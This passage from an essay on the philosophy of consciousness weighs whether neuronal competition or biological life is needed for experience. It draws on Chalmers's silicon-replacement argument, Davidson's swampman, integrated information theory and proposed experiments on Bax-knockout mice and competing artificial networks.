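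A neuron can maintain itself without competing. A sympathetic neuron alone in a dish with plenty of NGF has no rivals, but it still takes in nutrients and replaces its proteins, and it would die if it stopped. Self-maintenance and competition are easy to confuse because a neuron that loses a competition dies. If Seth or Thompson is right, the important feature that gradient-trained networks lack is life rather than competition.

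Life cannot be sufficient for consciousness, since liver cells also maintain themselves and few people think livers are conscious. It is harder to find out whether life is necessary. Every being we confidently regard as conscious is alive, but it also has a carbon-based body and an evolutionary history, so life might not be the feature that matters.

Tononi's later theory, integrated information theory, gives grounds for rejecting conscious software without appealing to life. It identifies consciousness with the way a physical system's parts affect one another. According to Farisco and colleagues, the theory implies that a digital simulation of a brain cannot be conscious but that a silicon machine built from neuron-like parts could be, though neither would contain living cells.

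### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on what a system's parts do, and that their material matters only if it changes what they do. In 1995 Chalmers defended a version of this view by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so the person's behaviour never changes.

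If consciousness needed living neurons, it would have to disappear at some point as the surgeons replaced them with silicon. It might vanish when they replaced one particular neuron, but it seems arbitrary that a single cell would make such a difference. Or it might fade, and halfway through, the person might see faint pink while sincerely reporting bright red, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers found this very hard to believe and concluded that the person with a silicon brain would probably be as conscious as before.

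A chip doesn't need BDNF to survive. If Chalmers is right, consciousness can continue in a brain where neurons neither compete nor live.

A critic of Chalmers could answer that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. Edelman described to Kruglinski a stroke patient who was unaware of the left side of his world. The neurologist Edoardo Bisiach moved the patient's left hand into view and asked whose it was. The patient said it was Bisiach's, and that a man with three arms must have three hands. But the stroke had damaged how the patient's brain worked, whereas the chips in Chalmers's example preserve every function. The case shows that people can make such errors after an injury, but the critic needs to show that they could make them with every function intact.

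Seth answers that the chips may be impossible to make. In 2023 Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed that some neurons fire partly to use up excess energy, which prevents the build-up of harmful by-products. A chip that fired for the same reasons would need something like a metabolism. Rosa Cao argues more generally that strict functionalism puts tight limits on the materials that could do a neuron's job, especially for functions that do not break down into simpler ones.

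This weakens the claim that silicon could perfectly replace a neuron, but it leaves open whether the missing details matter to experience. A chip that fired at the right times without producing the by-products might be enough for experience.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only systems that preserve the brain's fine-grained organisation. It doesn't imply that existing gradient-trained networks are conscious, since they are organised very differently.

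### Building a brain and sustaining experience

Competition between neurons might be necessary only to develop a brain capable of consciousness, or it might have to continue for as long as the brain is conscious. The evidence against the second possibility is much stronger than the evidence against the first.

Competition for survival is too slow to produce each moment of experience. Edelman estimated that the core integrates signals in under half a second. A sympathetic neuron without NGF takes two or three days to die, long enough for hundreds of thousands of such moments.

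Consciousness also disappears in deep, dreamless sleep and returns on waking, while the population of neurons stays almost the same. A history of competition therefore cannot be enough for consciousness, since a person has the same history asleep and awake. Competition might still have been necessary for the brain to develop the capacity for consciousness.

Newborn cells in the hippocampus are the most likely competitors in an adult brain, but they probably don't keep anyone conscious. Edelman and colleagues point out that people can remain conscious after losing the hippocampus. Their example is Henry Molaison, whose surgery left him unable to form new lasting memories. Later scans found that he had kept part of his hippocampus, but a few new neurons there seem very unlikely to have kept him conscious. By contrast, damage to certain small clusters of cells in the thalamus can end consciousness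 permanently. These cells send axons throughout the cortex, and their wide influence is more likely to explain this effect than any competition among them.

Timing is a weaker argument against competition having a role in building the conscious brain. Most neuron death happens before adulthood, but not necessarily before experience begins. Farisco and colleagues suggest that a human fetus at 25–30 weeks may be minimally conscious, at a stage of brain development similar to a newborn mouse's. If newborn mice are also minimally conscious, their experience begins before many of their cortical interneurons die. This overlap wouldn't show that experience depends on the deaths, because many other parts of the brain are developing in the same days.

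In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact physical duplicate of him. He was writing about thought and meaning, but the case also applies to consciousness. The duplicate's neurons never competed with one another, so it can be conscious only if consciousness doesn't require a history of competition. Many people find it obvious that the duplicate would see and feel as Davidson did.

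Fred Dretske disagreed in 1995. He thought that a visual experience depends on the visual system having the function of providing certain information, and that evolution gives it this function. The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so Dretske accepted that it would have no experiences. This is an argument that consciousness requires a history of selection, but Dretske meant selection among organisms.

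Combining Dretske's theory with Garson's may be the most promising way to defend the four-premise argument. If selection among synapses can create new functions, as Garson thinks, it might help make experience possible. A defender would still have to explain why gradient descent could not do the same, since it too adjusts each weight according to that weight's effects. They would also have to show that competition between whole neurons adds something that selection among synapses cannot.

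### Blocking the deaths or simulating the shortage

If adult mice without Bax are conscious, then a mammal can be conscious without the neuron deaths these mice avoid. That would be significant evidence against a strong version of the argument, which holds that consciousness depends on the losing neurons dying.

The mice are a less decisive test of competition itself. Their neurons can still compete for trophic factors, as the small neurons in their sympathetic ganglia suggest, and their synapses may compete as usual. Because the mice still have a shortage of trophic factors but not the deaths it normally causes, they test only whether the losing neurons have to die.

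Researchers also cannot ask a mouse about its experience, but they could use an indirect marker. The cortex usually responds to a brief pulse of stimulation in a more complex way when an animal is awake than when it is deeply anaesthetised. If mice without Bax showed the normal difference, their extra neurons would probably not have disrupted the kind of brain activity associated with consciousness. The result would not count for or against Seth's view, because these mice are as alive as any others.

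Researchers can run the opposite test in software by adding competition where there was none. Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven took a step in this direction in 2022 with a network that classified pictures of digits or clothing. Classifying a picture could change the network's learning rate, and so affect how well it learned later. This sometimes helped it adapt when the correct labels changed. The network had something like a need, but its units did not compete for a limited resource.

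Programmers could compare a network whose units compete for simulated trophic factor with one that loses units at random. If only the competing network developed a widely integrated, highly varied pattern of activity like the one Tononi and Edelman described, this would suggest that competition helps build such a pattern. It would not show whether the pattern is enough for consciousness.

The network's own reports would be poor evidence of consciousness. Edelman told Kruglinski that scientists could be fairly sure an artefact was conscious if it could report in some kind of language and kept passing tests that they continually changed. His criterion was more persuasive before networks were trained on enormous amounts of human writing, from which they learn to describe experiences whether or not they have any.

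If the competing network seemed more conscious by some better test, Seth could still object that nothing in the computer was struggling to stay alive. A functionalist would ask what the surviving units had learned to do, and whether programmers could have produced the same organisation without competition.
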